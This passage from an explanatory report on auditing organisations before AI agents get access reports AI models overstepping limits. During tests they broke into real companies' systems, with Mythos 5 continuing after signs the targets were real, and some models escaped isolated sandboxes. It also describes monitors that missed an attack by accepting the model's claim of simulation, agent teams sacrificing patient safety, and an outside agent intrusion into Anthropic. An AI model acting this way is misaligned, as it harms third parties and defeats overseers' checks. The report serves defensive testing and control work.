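To test this, the researchers restarted the models partway through the recorded runs and changed the evidence they saw. Mythos 5 kept attacking when given clearer evidence that the systems were real, and stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when there were signs that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model had stopped during the original run but continued in most of the repeats, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

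In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The models took such actions only after stating that their environment was simulated, which was true here, so the rates may not apply to real systems.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* interprets the four incidents as a problem in the supply chain for evaluations rather than as four separate model failures. That interpretation is right about prevention, and Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. But Anthropic's experiments show that the harm also depended on which model was running and what evidence it had. Anthropic's September assessment is more credible than its other one because it rests on more evidence and is less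 flattering to Anthropic's product.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed to investigate all four incidents. The initial agreement was for eight weeks and gave METR access to transcripts and staff, who may share confidential information. METR had apparently published no findings by early December 2026, so the main account of the models' behaviour is still Anthropic's.

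### The same fault at other laboratories

Google, OpenAI and Meta had similar incidents in tests that Irregular ran. In May 2026, Google's Gemini got into the systems of three companies. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that the model guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public code repository in the other two. It stopped each time after it identified the company as real.

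Google called this "mistaken identity" and said the model had acted appropriately, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026), which relays reporting by The Verge. Stopping was better than continuing, but by then the model had entered the companies' systems. Google disclosed the incidents only after The Wall Street Journal asked about them.

OpenAI (2026) described a model that had also been told it had no internet access. It broke into a real website with the same name as the fictional target. According to IBM, a model at Meta with unintended internet access exploited a weakness in an outside service.

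Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the later disclosures concern the same underlying issue as Anthropic's, so these four reports are not independent evidence. Irregular's engineers had invented a company name for one test, and their background check missed a little-known real domain with the same name. Models from several laboratories then attacked that domain. One supplier's mistake affected several customers, none of which had tested the connection well enough to find it.

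The companies' accounts of why the connection was open also differ. Irregular told The Wall Street Journal that internet access was unintentional. A source quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) said the sandbox had internet access to make the tests realistic, and that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures. Both accounts could be partly true if each side assumed the other had settled the matter.

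The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access in July 2026 so that they could download tools, and recorded 19 unauthorised actions against outside people and services. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The institute had told the models which networks they could attack and named several systems that were off limits, but had not explained how they could use the internet. Its experience is a reason to doubt that a clear statement of scope is enough, although Anthropic had suggested that one would probably have kept its models off the internet.

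In an initial scan, however, METR (2026) found no evidence that agents had hacked third parties during its own evaluations.

### Faults found by somebody else's agent

The organisations that these models broke into had not deployed them and had no say in the tests, so even a firm that bans AI agents could have been among them. One company happened to share its name with a fictional target. The security company had a scanner that automatically installed new packages from a public library. The research model reached a third organisation after scanning thousands of others.

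A firm can limit how many actions its own agents take, but other people's agents can also reach anything it exposes to the internet. It can't control how often those agents try, so it has to remove the faults or limit the damage each fault can cause.

Criminals with ordinary software were already looking for the same weaknesses. Ross McKerchar, a security executive at Sophos, argues in *When AI doesn't know the target is real* that the controls that stop human attackers also stop agents. These incidents support his argument, since none of the three that Anthropic first disclosed involved a new or complex vulnerability, and Irregular noted that the domain with the matching name lacked several common security practices. Agents add to the number of attempts, and they may break into a firm they weren't looking for.

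The audit should therefore cover everything outsiders can reach, even in departments that will never use an agent. It should look for the faults described here, such as weak passwords, services without a login, developer pages that reveal credentials, and automated systems that hold keys and run third-party software. The firm should also publish an address for security reports and make sure somebody checks it. Anthropic was still trying to reach one of the three organisations when it published its July report.

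Two of the organisations had noticed nothing, so a firm that has detected no incidents can't conclude that nobody has found its faults. Laboratories were also slow to notice problems. Anthropic's earliest case went unnoticed for about seven months, and Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher quoted in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* (Nolan, 2026), was concerned that the tests seemed to lack real-time monitoring.

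### Why a statement of isolation is not evidence

A prompt, contract or diagram records what somebody intended, but the current settings of machines and networks determine whether a connection works. Those settings can change without anyone updating the document. The document can also be wrong from the start, as was the statement in Anthropic's tests that there was no internet access.

An auditor can't rely on labels either. In the thread *Development Database?*, a Replit user noticed that the platform had started to label a database "Development" even though it held real customers' data. Replit's documentation warns that a setting that reads "production" in the agent's workspace describes Replit's own platform, and doesn't mean that the workspace uses the live database.

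Wrongly telling an agent that it is working in a test system can also make it more dangerous. Anthropic's models treated real systems as fake partly because Anthropic had told them everything they could reach was simulated. A company that tells a coding agent "this is only staging" gives it a similar reason to be careless. If nobody has tested that claim, it is safer to tell the agent that the systems may be real.

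An auditor also cannot rely on a clean series of ordinary test runs. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so if the cases had been spread evenly, somebody who watched 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of seeing one. The connection could be open throughout those runs without a model using it to attack anybody. An auditor who tries to connect directly can find an open route on the first try.

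### Three ways to check and enforce the separation

The most direct check is to attempt the forbidden connections from inside the agent's environment, using the agent's identity and network. A short script is better than asking the agent to try, because the script does the same thing each time. It should try to open a harmless web page that the organisation controls, then try to connect to the live database, its backups and any internal service that the agent shouldn't reach. As in the earlier test of credentials, the script only needs to check whether each system answers and accepts the login, without writing anything.

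Every attempt should fail, but an attempt can also fail because the web page is offline or the script is broken. To rule these out, the auditor should also open the same page from a machine that is allowed to reach it, and use the script to make one permitted connection from the agent's environment. If both succeed and the forbidden attempt fails, something is probably blocking the route.

The next check looks for shared or copied data. The auditor writes a marker record in the test system, such as a customer with an unmistakable invented name, and searches for it in the live database and on the live site. The record should not trigger an email or a card charge if it reaches a live system. The auditor searches again the next day, because some systems copy data overnight. The auditor can then create another marker in the live system and look for it in the test system, which shows whether real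 customers' data is being copied there. The auditor deletes both markers afterwards.

Replit's documentation recommends that customers run a similar check. They look for a recent record from the live application, such as a new order, in the database labelled as production. They then compare the database addresses in the settings and check for other stored connections that the application might be using instead.

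The auditor needs both checks. At DataTalks.Club, the two versions of the platform had separate databases, so a marker in the test database might never have appeared in the live one. But the two versions shared a state file, which let one command delete both. Trying to connect to the live systems with the agent's credentials would have shown that the agent could reach them. The auditor should also read any infrastructure record that the agent can use and check that it lists no live systems.

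The strongest measure is to give live systems their own account with the cloud provider, with separate logins. If the agent's credentials work only in the test account, a wrong command or a swapped state file can't delete anything in the live one. Grigorev recommends this for teams and considers it a better defence than blocking particular commands, since a capable agent can often find another way to do the same thing. Wang and colleagues' results with text filters are consistent with this. A separate account doesn't protect live systems if a live password is stored on the test machine, so this measure depends on the credential search described earlier.

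Separate accounts take extra work to set up and maintain. Grigorev decided this was too much for one person and kept a single account, with a separate Terraform project and independent backups. That may be reasonable for a course platform that can survive a day offline, but it would be harder to justify for a company like PocketOS, whose customers could not look up their bookings during the outage.

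All these checks go out of date. A developer may reconnect two databases for convenience, or somebody may register a domain that matches an invented name. Irregular now plans to recheck its tests before every run. An ordinary company could run the connection script automatically each time an agent's environment starts, and refuse to start the agent if a forbidden connection succeeds.

Connection tests also can't rule out a route that nobody knows about. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models got out of an isolated test through a previously unknown software flaw. So the organisation also needs to monitor the network while the agent is working. Three days after its test began, the UK institute noticed its models' activity because of unusual data transfers, and contained it within about an hour. It is now adding monitoring that should block such activity as it happens.

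Monitoring should examine the agent's actions rather than its explanations of them. When Anthropic ran new monitors on the old transcripts, those that reviewed the models' written reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident because they too accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated.

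## Testing the organisation on purpose before the agent does

Some faults don't show up in any list of credentials, old functions or connections, because every part of the system works as intended. They cause harm only when two actors act in a particular order, or when several react to one another. Suppose an agent finds an empty storage folder and asks permission to delete it. A manager approves the request an hour later, but by then a second agent has started saving invoices there, and the first agent deletes them. An auditor who reviewed either agent alone might find nothing wrong. The most direct way to find such a fault is to run the agents together and delay one of them.

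Ordinary automation had faults of this kind long before AI agents. One contributed to a US stock market crash in 2010, and another took down much of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, in October 2025.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

DynamoDB is an AWS database service that customers and many other AWS services depend on. Programs find it through DNS, the internet's system for turning names into the numerical addresses of machines. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes two kinds of program that keep these address records up to date. One, the Planner, regularly writes a new plan listing which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of the other, the Enactor, apply the plans independently, so that the work continues if one copy fails.

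On the night of 19 October, this arrangement failed in the following way:

1. One Enactor picked up a plan and checked that it was newer than the plan in use. It then met unusual delays and worked through its list of addresses slowly.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner wrote many newer plans. A second Enactor took one of them and quickly applied it everywhere.
3. The second Enactor then started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one just applied.
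4. At the same time, the delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address in the region and replaced the new plan with its old one. It had checked the plan's age only at the start, and that check was now out of date.
5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in use. This removed every machine from the address record.
6. The deletion left the system in an inconsistent state in which no Enactor could apply another plan, so staff had to repair the record by hand.

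AWS calls this a latent race condition, a dormant fault whose effect depends on the order in which separate processes act. The age check and the clean-up were both sensible and worked whenever the Enactors ran at normal speed.

The record for the Northern Virginia region became empty at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers identified DNS as the cause within 50 minutes and restored the records by 2:25 a.m., but the disruption continued until 2:20 p.m. because other services had developed problems of their own.

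The worst of these was in EC2, which rents out virtual servers. EC2's management system holds a lease on each physical machine and has to check the machine every few minutes to keep the lease. Those checks need DynamoDB, so leases expired during the outage. When DynamoDB returned, the system tried to renew them all at once. There were so many that attempts timed out, and the retries made the queue longer. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers tried several remedies before they began limiting incoming work and restarting some of the management machines at 4:14 a.m. They had all the leases back by 5:28 a.m.

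New servers then started without working network connections, because a backlog of network settings had built up. As a result, automatic health checks in the load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, kept taking healthy machines out of service and putting them back until engineers switched off part of the automation at 9:36 a.m. Lambda, which runs customers' code on demand, and call centres that use Amazon Connect also had errors. Customers could not open a support case for almost three hours.

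AWS switched off the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition. It also promised to add tests of EC2's recovery process to its existing large-scale tests, which had evidently missed the problem. Even a company that tests a great deal can therefore leave its recovery process untested.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, jointly investigated the 2010 crash and released their findings on 30 September that year (CFTC, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, 2010). *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the central passages.

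At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, when traders were already nervous, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The program aimed to sell 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, with no price limit or schedule.

Trading volume was a poor guide to how much selling the market could absorb. If the market trades 10,000 contracts in one minute, such a program sells 900 in the next minute. If other programs then pass the same contracts back and forth until volume reaches 50,000 a minute, the program sells 4,500, even though no new buyer has arrived.

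High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very rapidly, were among the first to buy from the fund. They built up about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 between 2:41 and 2:44 p.m., according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. By 2:45 p.m. the fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and offers to buy had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning.

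At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices stabilised and soon began to recover, and by 3:08 p.m. they had nearly returned to their earlier level. But the pause applied only to the futures, and some individual shares and funds kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels.

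Kirilenko and colleagues examined E-mini trades by every account on the day of the crash and the three days before it. They found that high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell, whereas slower market makers did. Together, the two groups never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb an order for 75,000. If this is right, anyone watching the high-frequency programs on three calm days would have seen much the same behaviour as in the crash. The difference was the pressure on the market, so a test on a quiet day would probably have missed the problem.

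The two accounts are not independent, because the regulators based part of theirs on an early version of this research. The role of the fund's program is also disputed. Nanex, a market data company, argued that none of the program's orders would trade immediately at the prices on offer, while a later study found that half of them would.

An instruction to an agent can also set a target without a limit. If an agent is told to "keep retrying until the queue is empty" and each retry adds an item to the queue, it will never finish. The instruction looks harmless, but testing it with a growing queue would reveal the flaw.

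### Perrow's objection to relying on tests

The sociologist Charles Perrow would not have expected tests to find every fault of this kind. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), prompted by the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in tightly coupled systems whose parts interact in ways that nobody planned or can easily see. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another with little slack or time to intervene. Extra safety devices may not help, because each adds another part that can interact with the rest.

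The AWS outage fits this argument. AWS ran several Enactors to make the system more resilient, but the race condition could only occur with more than one running. The load balancers' health checks, also meant as protection, removed working machines. Agents may couple a system more tightly by removing the pauses in which an employee would have checked the result of one step before starting the next.

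But a test can make a failure shorter or smaller without predicting its cause. AWS could have rehearsed losing DynamoDB without knowing about the race condition, and a large enough rehearsal would probably have revealed the problem with EC2's leases. The disruption lasted 14 hours and 32 minutes, of which repairing the address records took 2 hours and 37 minutes. Most of the remaining time went on recoveries that staff could have practised. Similarly, the exchange's safeguard paused trading regardless of why prices were falling.

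Perrow's argument therefore gives organisations little reason to skip testing, though it is a good reason not to call a system safe just because it has passed its tests. Perrow thought that society should abandon some technologies, including nuclear power, because no precaution would make them safe enough. Where even a short failure of a system would be intolerable, an organisation can take the much milder step of not giving the agent access to it.

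### How to run the tests

Chaos engineering means breaking parts of a system on purpose to see whether the rest keeps working. Netflix popularised it from around 2010 with Chaos Monkey, a program that switched off servers at random during working hours, when engineers could respond. Engineers first choose a measure of normal service, such as the number of films customers start each minute. They predict that it will stay steady, cause a failure and compare the result with the prediction. A rehearsed failure, or game day, also tests the staff. They might have to restore a missing database using only the written instructions, while the person who usually does it stays out of the room.

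Before granting an agent access, an organisation could combine these methods as follows:

1. Build a copy of the system with invented data, and confirm that it has no route to the live one.
2. Write down what normal service looks like, what should happen in each test and when to stop.
3. Run a script that takes the most destructive actions the agent's identity allows, through the same interface that the agent would use.
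4. Restore everything from backup and time how long it takes.
5. Delay or remove one component while the others keep running. For example, hold a job for ten minutes between its check and its change, start the same job twice, or make a shared service unavailable for two hours.
6. Add decoy credentials and run the agent on ordinary tasks many times.
7. Fix whatever failed and repeat the test.

The script comes before the agent because it is a simpler test of whether an action is possible. If the script deletes the copied database, the agent could too, however careful it seems. A blocked attempt is also good evidence, because a permission check normally returns the same result every time. But the attempt has to go through the interface the agent would use, since two interfaces to the same system can behave differently, as Railway's dashboard and API did.

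A backup job can report success even if nobody can use the backup. To test this, staff should rebuild the database from the backup on an empty machine, count the records and find the date of the newest one. They should do this without any credentials the agent could reach, since they would have to revoke those in a real incident.

A decoy credential looks like a real key but permits nothing, and it alerts the organisation to any attempt to use it. The auditor can put decoys where the earlier search found real keys. To recreate the situation at PocketOS, the auditor would give the agent a login that fails and leave a decoy for another account in an unrelated file. The agent should report the failed login. If it tries the decoy instead, it has gone beyond its mandate, but no data is lost. Reading the decoy without trying it is weaker evidence of overreach, because an agent may open many files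 while searching for something else.

As a matched control, the agent's login should work in half of the runs. If the agent tries the decoy key only when its own login fails, broken logins are dangerous and repairing them quickly will reduce the risk. The decoy should resemble the company's other keys in name and format, since an agent that recognises a test may behave better than usual.

The stopping rule should allow for the possibility that the copy is less isolated than it appears. Staff should stop the test at once if a marker record appears in a live system, if traffic leaves the copy, or if the monitoring fails. One named person should have the authority to stop the test without asking anyone, and should practise stopping a harmless run first. Damage inside the copy is not a reason to stop, because the organisation needs to know how far it spreads. A rehearsal on a live system needs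 a stricter rule, such as stopping when completed orders fall 2% below their usual level for that hour.

The table lists what to measure, with values from incidents described so far.

| Measure | Value in a real incident |
|---|---|
| Time until staff found the cause | 50 minutes at AWS |
| Time until the harmful action stopped | About 45 minutes at Knight Capital |
| Time until full service returned | 14.5 hours at AWS |
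| Age of the newest data that staff could restore themselves | Three months at PocketOS |
| Other systems affected | EC2, load balancers, Lambda and others at AWS |

A test on a small copy can miss faults that depend on size. AWS has not published figures for its leases, but suppose a system can renew 200 a second and each request expires after five minutes. With 1,000 machines, it renews every lease in five seconds, so the test would pass every time. With 100,000, it needs more than eight minutes, so 40,000 requests expire and return to the queue. If a full-size copy costs too much, the auditor can slow the small copy's management system in proportion. This is less realistic but may reveal the same problem.

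### How many clean runs are enough

The earlier formula for dormant faults also applies to test runs. If p is now the proportion of runs in which an agent causes harm, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)^n. To find how high p could be after a clean series, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For large n, the solution is close to p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is a 95% upper bound, meaning that if the true rate were higher, a series this clean would occur less than 5% of the time.

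| Runs without harm | 95% upper bound on the rate | Harmful runs this allows per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 100 |
| 100 | 3% | 30 |
| 300 | 1% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |

Wang and colleagues' limit of about 11% for 30 runs, given earlier, is slightly higher because it comes from a different formula. Either way, 30 clean runs are much weaker evidence than they seem. An agent that causes harm in 1% of its runs has about a 74% chance of completing 30 without causing harm. If the organisation gives that agent 100 tasks a day, it will cause harm about once a day on average.

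Showing that an agent causes harm in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs takes about 3,000 runs without harm. That is expensive but feasible. At the average cost and speed of DoorDash's flag removals, 3,000 runs would cost about $14,400 and take 690 hours, or about a day and a half with 20 copies running at once. If one run causes harm, the organisation needs about 4,700 runs in total to support the same claim.

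Planting the hazard on purpose can reduce the number of test runs needed. Suppose a shared database or a stray key comes up in one task in 50. Only about one ordinary run in 50 would then test how the agent handles it. If every test run contains the hazard, 60 clean runs show that the agent causes harm in less than about 5% of such cases. Because the hazard comes up in one task in 50, this puts the harm it causes at less than about 0.1% of all tasks, a bound that would otherwise take 3,000 runs. But this bound covers only the planted hazard, and it depends on an estimate of how often the hazard comes up. If the true figure is one task in ten, the bound rises to 0.5%.

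The formula also works only if the test runs resemble the agent's future work. Running one task 3,000 times reveals little about how the agent will handle others. Because harm depends so much on the situation, it is usually better to run 100 different tasks 30 times each. The simple bound then no longer applies exactly, because runs of the same task tend to have similar results. The organisation can start with Wang and colleagues' reconstructions, but it should add tasks built around its own faults.

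The organisation should set the number of runs beforehand and count all of them. If the twelfth run causes harm and the team rewrites the agent's instructions, the count starts again. Eighteen clean runs after the change give an upper bound of about 17% on the rate of harmful runs, even if the team reports that 29 of 30 runs were clean. A team that keeps changing the instructions until it gets 30 clean runs may have been lucky on the last attempt, so it should confirm the result with new tasks.

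### When several agents share the work

An agent that behaves well alone may not do so in a team. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) gave the same programming tasks to single agents and to teams of nine, each with one manager and eight programmers. Every agent in a team ran on the same model.

In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose between patient safety and the cost limit. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27, which at $4,000 each would cost $108,000, more than the $100,000 allowed.

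Teams chose savings more often than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, the average share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The difference was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and about one point for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, a system for recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest difference of the five models, at 3 points, so a small difference on one task doesn't guarantee a small difference on another.

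The researchers had a language model read the transcripts of the sepsis runs. It found that teams tested the finished program less often than single agents, noticed harm to patients less often and were less likely to try to fix the harm they noticed. Each programmer tended to stay within its own part of the work. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on safety. The gap fell to 4 points after the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it.

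This supports the explanation that responsibility was spread too thinly, but doesn't prove it. The model that read the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its judgements, although it had to quote evidence for them. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the difference only for Opus 4.7. All the models were Anthropic's.

Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, nor did giving them a group chat. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements first. Even then, the team of Opus 4.6 agents scored about 8 points below a single agent on the news task.

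An organisation that plans to use a team of agents should test the whole team, because a single agent running without problems doesn't show that a team will. Srinivasan and colleagues took the idea of diffused responsibility from research on people, so it can also apply to the people who run an audit. If the database staff test the database and the network staff test the network, nobody may test what happens when an agent uses both. One person should be responsible for that test and have the authority to demand repairs in any department.

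### Cathedral's intrusion into Anthropic

Outsiders may test an organisation before it tests itself. In October 2026, Cathedral, a security start-up founded by former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, announced that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. The agents got in through third-party sales, personnel and IT software. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that they reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about advanced models.

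Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of systems, but said the agents had not touched customer conversations, source code or model weights (the files that contain a trained model). An Anthropic spokesperson told The Washington Post that the company's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that Anthropic cut off access the same day. According to *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026), Anthropic also said that Cathedral had first spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software. The 12 hours may therefore leave out failed attempts.

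The companies disagree about whether this test stayed within what Anthropic had agreed to. Anthropic invites outside researchers to look for weaknesses under published rules, and Cathedral worked under that programme. But according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the newspaper's story, Anthropic accused Cathedral of not fully following the rules and of not disclosing everything it had done inside the systems. Cathedral replied that it had accessed as little data as possible, in line with good practice in security research.

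Both companies have an interest in their own version. Cathedral, which sells security tools to the government and businesses, presented the result as a warning to American companies. Anthropic said Cathedral had exaggerated what the findings mean for national security. Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report at the newspaper's request. He thought the researchers had found significant problems and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better, though he called this a difficult problem for every company. His view is the closest thing to an independent assessment. Neither company has named the suppliers or the weaknesses, so outsiders can't check how serious the weaknesses were.

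The weaknesses were in Anthropic's systems whether or not Cathedral followed the rules, and Anthropic had the affected software switched off until the suppliers confirmed repairs. Anthropic could have tested the same software itself, with the suppliers' consent and a full record of what the testers opened. An organisation that invites outside testers should specify which suppliers' systems they may enter, what they must do if they reach personal data, and how soon they must report it. It should also require complete logs of their agents' actions, so that settling a disagreement about what the agents did doesn't depend on either side's word.

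## Setting limits and granting access in stages

Even after good tests, a system will still have undiscovered faults when an agent starts work in it. The organisation can reduce the harm from these faults by capping how much the agent may do before a person checks its work, and by widening its access gradually. Financial regulators faced the same problem when trading programs became too fast for people to supervise. Their rules are a useful model because they limit the damage from an error, whatever its cause.

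### What trading regulators required

Before 2011, some US brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name, without the broker checking them first. Traders called this naked access. Some brokers relied on customers' assurances that they had their own controls. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which ended the practice, gave an example of the danger. A faulty program sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If staff take two minutes to notice, the program has sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million. If all the orders were filled, a 1% move against the position would cost $7.2 million.

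The Market Access Rule (Code of Federal Regulations, *§ 240.15c3–5*, 2011) requires brokers to check orders before they reach the market. A broker's controls must reject orders that would take a customer or the broker over a preset financial limit, orders whose price or size looks wrong, and apparent duplicates. With narrow exceptions, the broker must keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control". It must review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule.

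The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) says that manual checks are enough for an order that a person writes on paper and trades by hand, but that checks must be automatic once any electronic system helps carry out the trade. A broker may use tools from an exchange or supplier, but it must find out whether they work rather than take the supplier's word for it.

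During the consultation, one firm called the proposal duplicative and costly, and another agreed that naked access was dangerous but saw no need to cover other routes to the market. The SEC replied that every route carries the same risks, and that prudent firms would have little to change. Knight Capital's loss supports the SEC's claim about routes, because the orders came from Knight's own router. But brokers had been required to comply since July 2011, more than a year before that loss, so a rule requiring limits does not guarantee that a firm sets good ones. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, still finds firms that set limits at unreasonable levels, can't justify the levels they chose, or don't make sure that temporary increases are reversed.

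European rules go further on stopping a program that is already running. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 19.7.2016* (2016) requires a firm to set limits on prices, order numbers and positions before it deploys a trading algorithm. The firm's system must also count how often a strategy repeats. After a set number of repeats, the system switches off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. Monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem.

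The firm must also be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, which the regulation calls "kill functionality". *Kill functionality* (2017), from the EU's markets regulator ESMA, explains that a firm with several trading systems can combine switches and procedures instead of connecting every system to one button, as long as a single decision is enough to withdraw every order or any chosen group of them. To choose a group, the firm has to know which algorithm and which trader or client each order came from.

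Exchanges provide further protection outside the firm. The rules of the UK's financial regulator, the FCA, require trading venues to limit how many orders each member sends per second, to have ways to manage volatility, and to be able to suspend a member and cancel its orders. After the crash of May 2010, US regulators and exchanges introduced pauses in the trading of individual shares. US exchanges also halt all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close.

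### Turning the rules into limits on an agent

Most of these controls have a close equivalent for an agent. The examples use an invented shop whose agent handles refunds and customer records.

| Trading control | Limit on an agent | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Credit or capital limit | Spending cap | $6,000 of refunds a day |
| Limit on messages | Rate limit | Two refunds a minute |
| Maximum order size | Ceiling on records changed | 20 customer records per task |
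| Rejection of duplicates | One action per item | One refund per order |
| Shutdown after repeated executions | Pause until a named person restarts the agent | Five failed attempts at the same step |
| Cancelling unexecuted orders | Stop that cancels waiting actions | Refunds not yet paid out |

These limits have to run outside the agent, in a program or service whose settings it can't change. The organisation should control them itself instead of relying on the agent's supplier. Under ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), which is guidance rather than law, a trading firm that uses another company's algorithms should be able to suspend the trading without the supplier's consent.

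One way to limit how many records an agent can change is to use a database transaction, a group of changes that the database either saves together or discards. A program between the agent and the database makes the change provisionally, counts the affected records, and saves the change only if the count is within the limit. If the agent leaves out the condition that selects one customer and tries to update all 50,000, the program discards the change. At DataTalks.Club, a limit of ten new resources would have stopped the agent before it created any duplicates.

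Such a program counts results, so the agent can't avoid the limit by rewording a command, as it can with many text filters. But the agent might split a large change into small ones. Trading programs routinely split orders, and ESMA expects firms to check the running total as well as each piece. The shop likewise needs a daily limit on records as well as a limit per task. It also needs one limit for all its agents together, because ten agents with a limit of $6,000 each could pay out $60,000.

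### What a cap does to the loss

Suppose the refund agent misreads a new returns policy and starts issuing five wrong refunds a minute at $80 each. The shop loses $400 a minute, which comes to $4,800 if a member of staff notices after 12 minutes and $192,000 if nobody notices for eight hours.

With a cap, the formula becomes

loss = the smaller of (damage per action × actions per minute × minutes until stopped) and the cap

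The shop normally refunds about $3,200 a day and has never refunded more than $5,000 in a day, so it sets the cap at $6,000. The agent reaches the cap after 15 minutes. The table assumes all the refunds are wrong.

| When somebody notices | No cap | Cap that resets at midnight | Cap that a person must reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 12 minutes | $4,800 | $4,800 | $4,800 |
| After 8 hours, on the same day | $192,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
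| From Friday 5 p.m. to Monday 9 a.m. | $1,536,000 | $24,000 | $6,000 |

The cap makes no difference when staff respond quickly, but it greatly reduces the loss when they are slow. The weekend row shows why reaching a cap should switch the agent off until somebody restarts it, as the European rule requires after repeated executions. Reaching the cap should also alert a person, since customers will be waiting for refunds they are owed.

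A rate limit alone gives weaker protection. At two refunds a minute, the eight-hour loss would still be $76,800. A limit of $200 per refund would not reduce the loss here, though it would stop a single mistaken refund of $50,000.

The cap must be low enough to limit the loss. A manager who never wants it to interrupt work might set it at $200,000, and the shop would then lose the full $192,000 in eight hours. If the shop raises its cap for a sale, the increase should expire automatically, because FINRA often finds gaps in how firms handle temporary increases.

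Slow errors stay under any reasonable cap. An agent that issues one wrong refund an hour loses $1,920 a day, and on most days the cap would not reveal it. Staff have to find these errors by checking samples of finished work. Caps also do little when a single action causes all the damage. At PocketOS, a limit of one deletion a day would still have allowed the deletion that caused the damage.

### Soft deletes and a stop that works

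A stop is more useful if an agent's actions wait before they take effect. It can't reverse completed actions, just as a firm's stop can't cancel a stock exchange order that has already become a trade. A soft delete takes effect only after a waiting period in which somebody can undo it. The organisation can delay other actions too, for example by holding outgoing emails for ten minutes. If the shop holds each refund for an hour and a member of staff notices the error after 12 minutes, pressing the stop cancels all 60 wrong refunds before the shop pays any of them.

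The waiting period before a deletion becomes permanent has to be longer than staff take to notice the deletion. With a 48-hour delay like the one Railway now applies to deletions through its API, something deleted at 6 p.m. on Friday is permanently gone at 6 p.m. on Sunday, before an office that closes at weekends has reopened. The delay also has to apply to every way the agent can delete data, including overwriting and emptying. The agent's login must not allow it to shorten the period or empty the recycle bin.

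Soft deletes take up storage, and they can conflict with a duty to erase a customer's data promptly. They also can't help with a leak, because nobody can take back a file that an outsider has copied.

To stop an agent fully, the organisation has to revoke its credentials, cancel its waiting actions and end any subagents or scheduled jobs it started. Sending the agent a message asking it to stop is not enough. As in a test, one named person should have the authority to stop the agent. Each shift should have such a person, and everyone who watches the agent should know who it is.

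Stopping an agent can cause harm if it has charged a customer but not yet recorded the order. The European Commission requires trading firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorder in the market, and to test their arrangements for doing so every year. An organisation can prepare for a stop by grouping steps that belong together, so that stopping the agent either completes the whole group or reverses it.

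### Three changes that went everywhere at once

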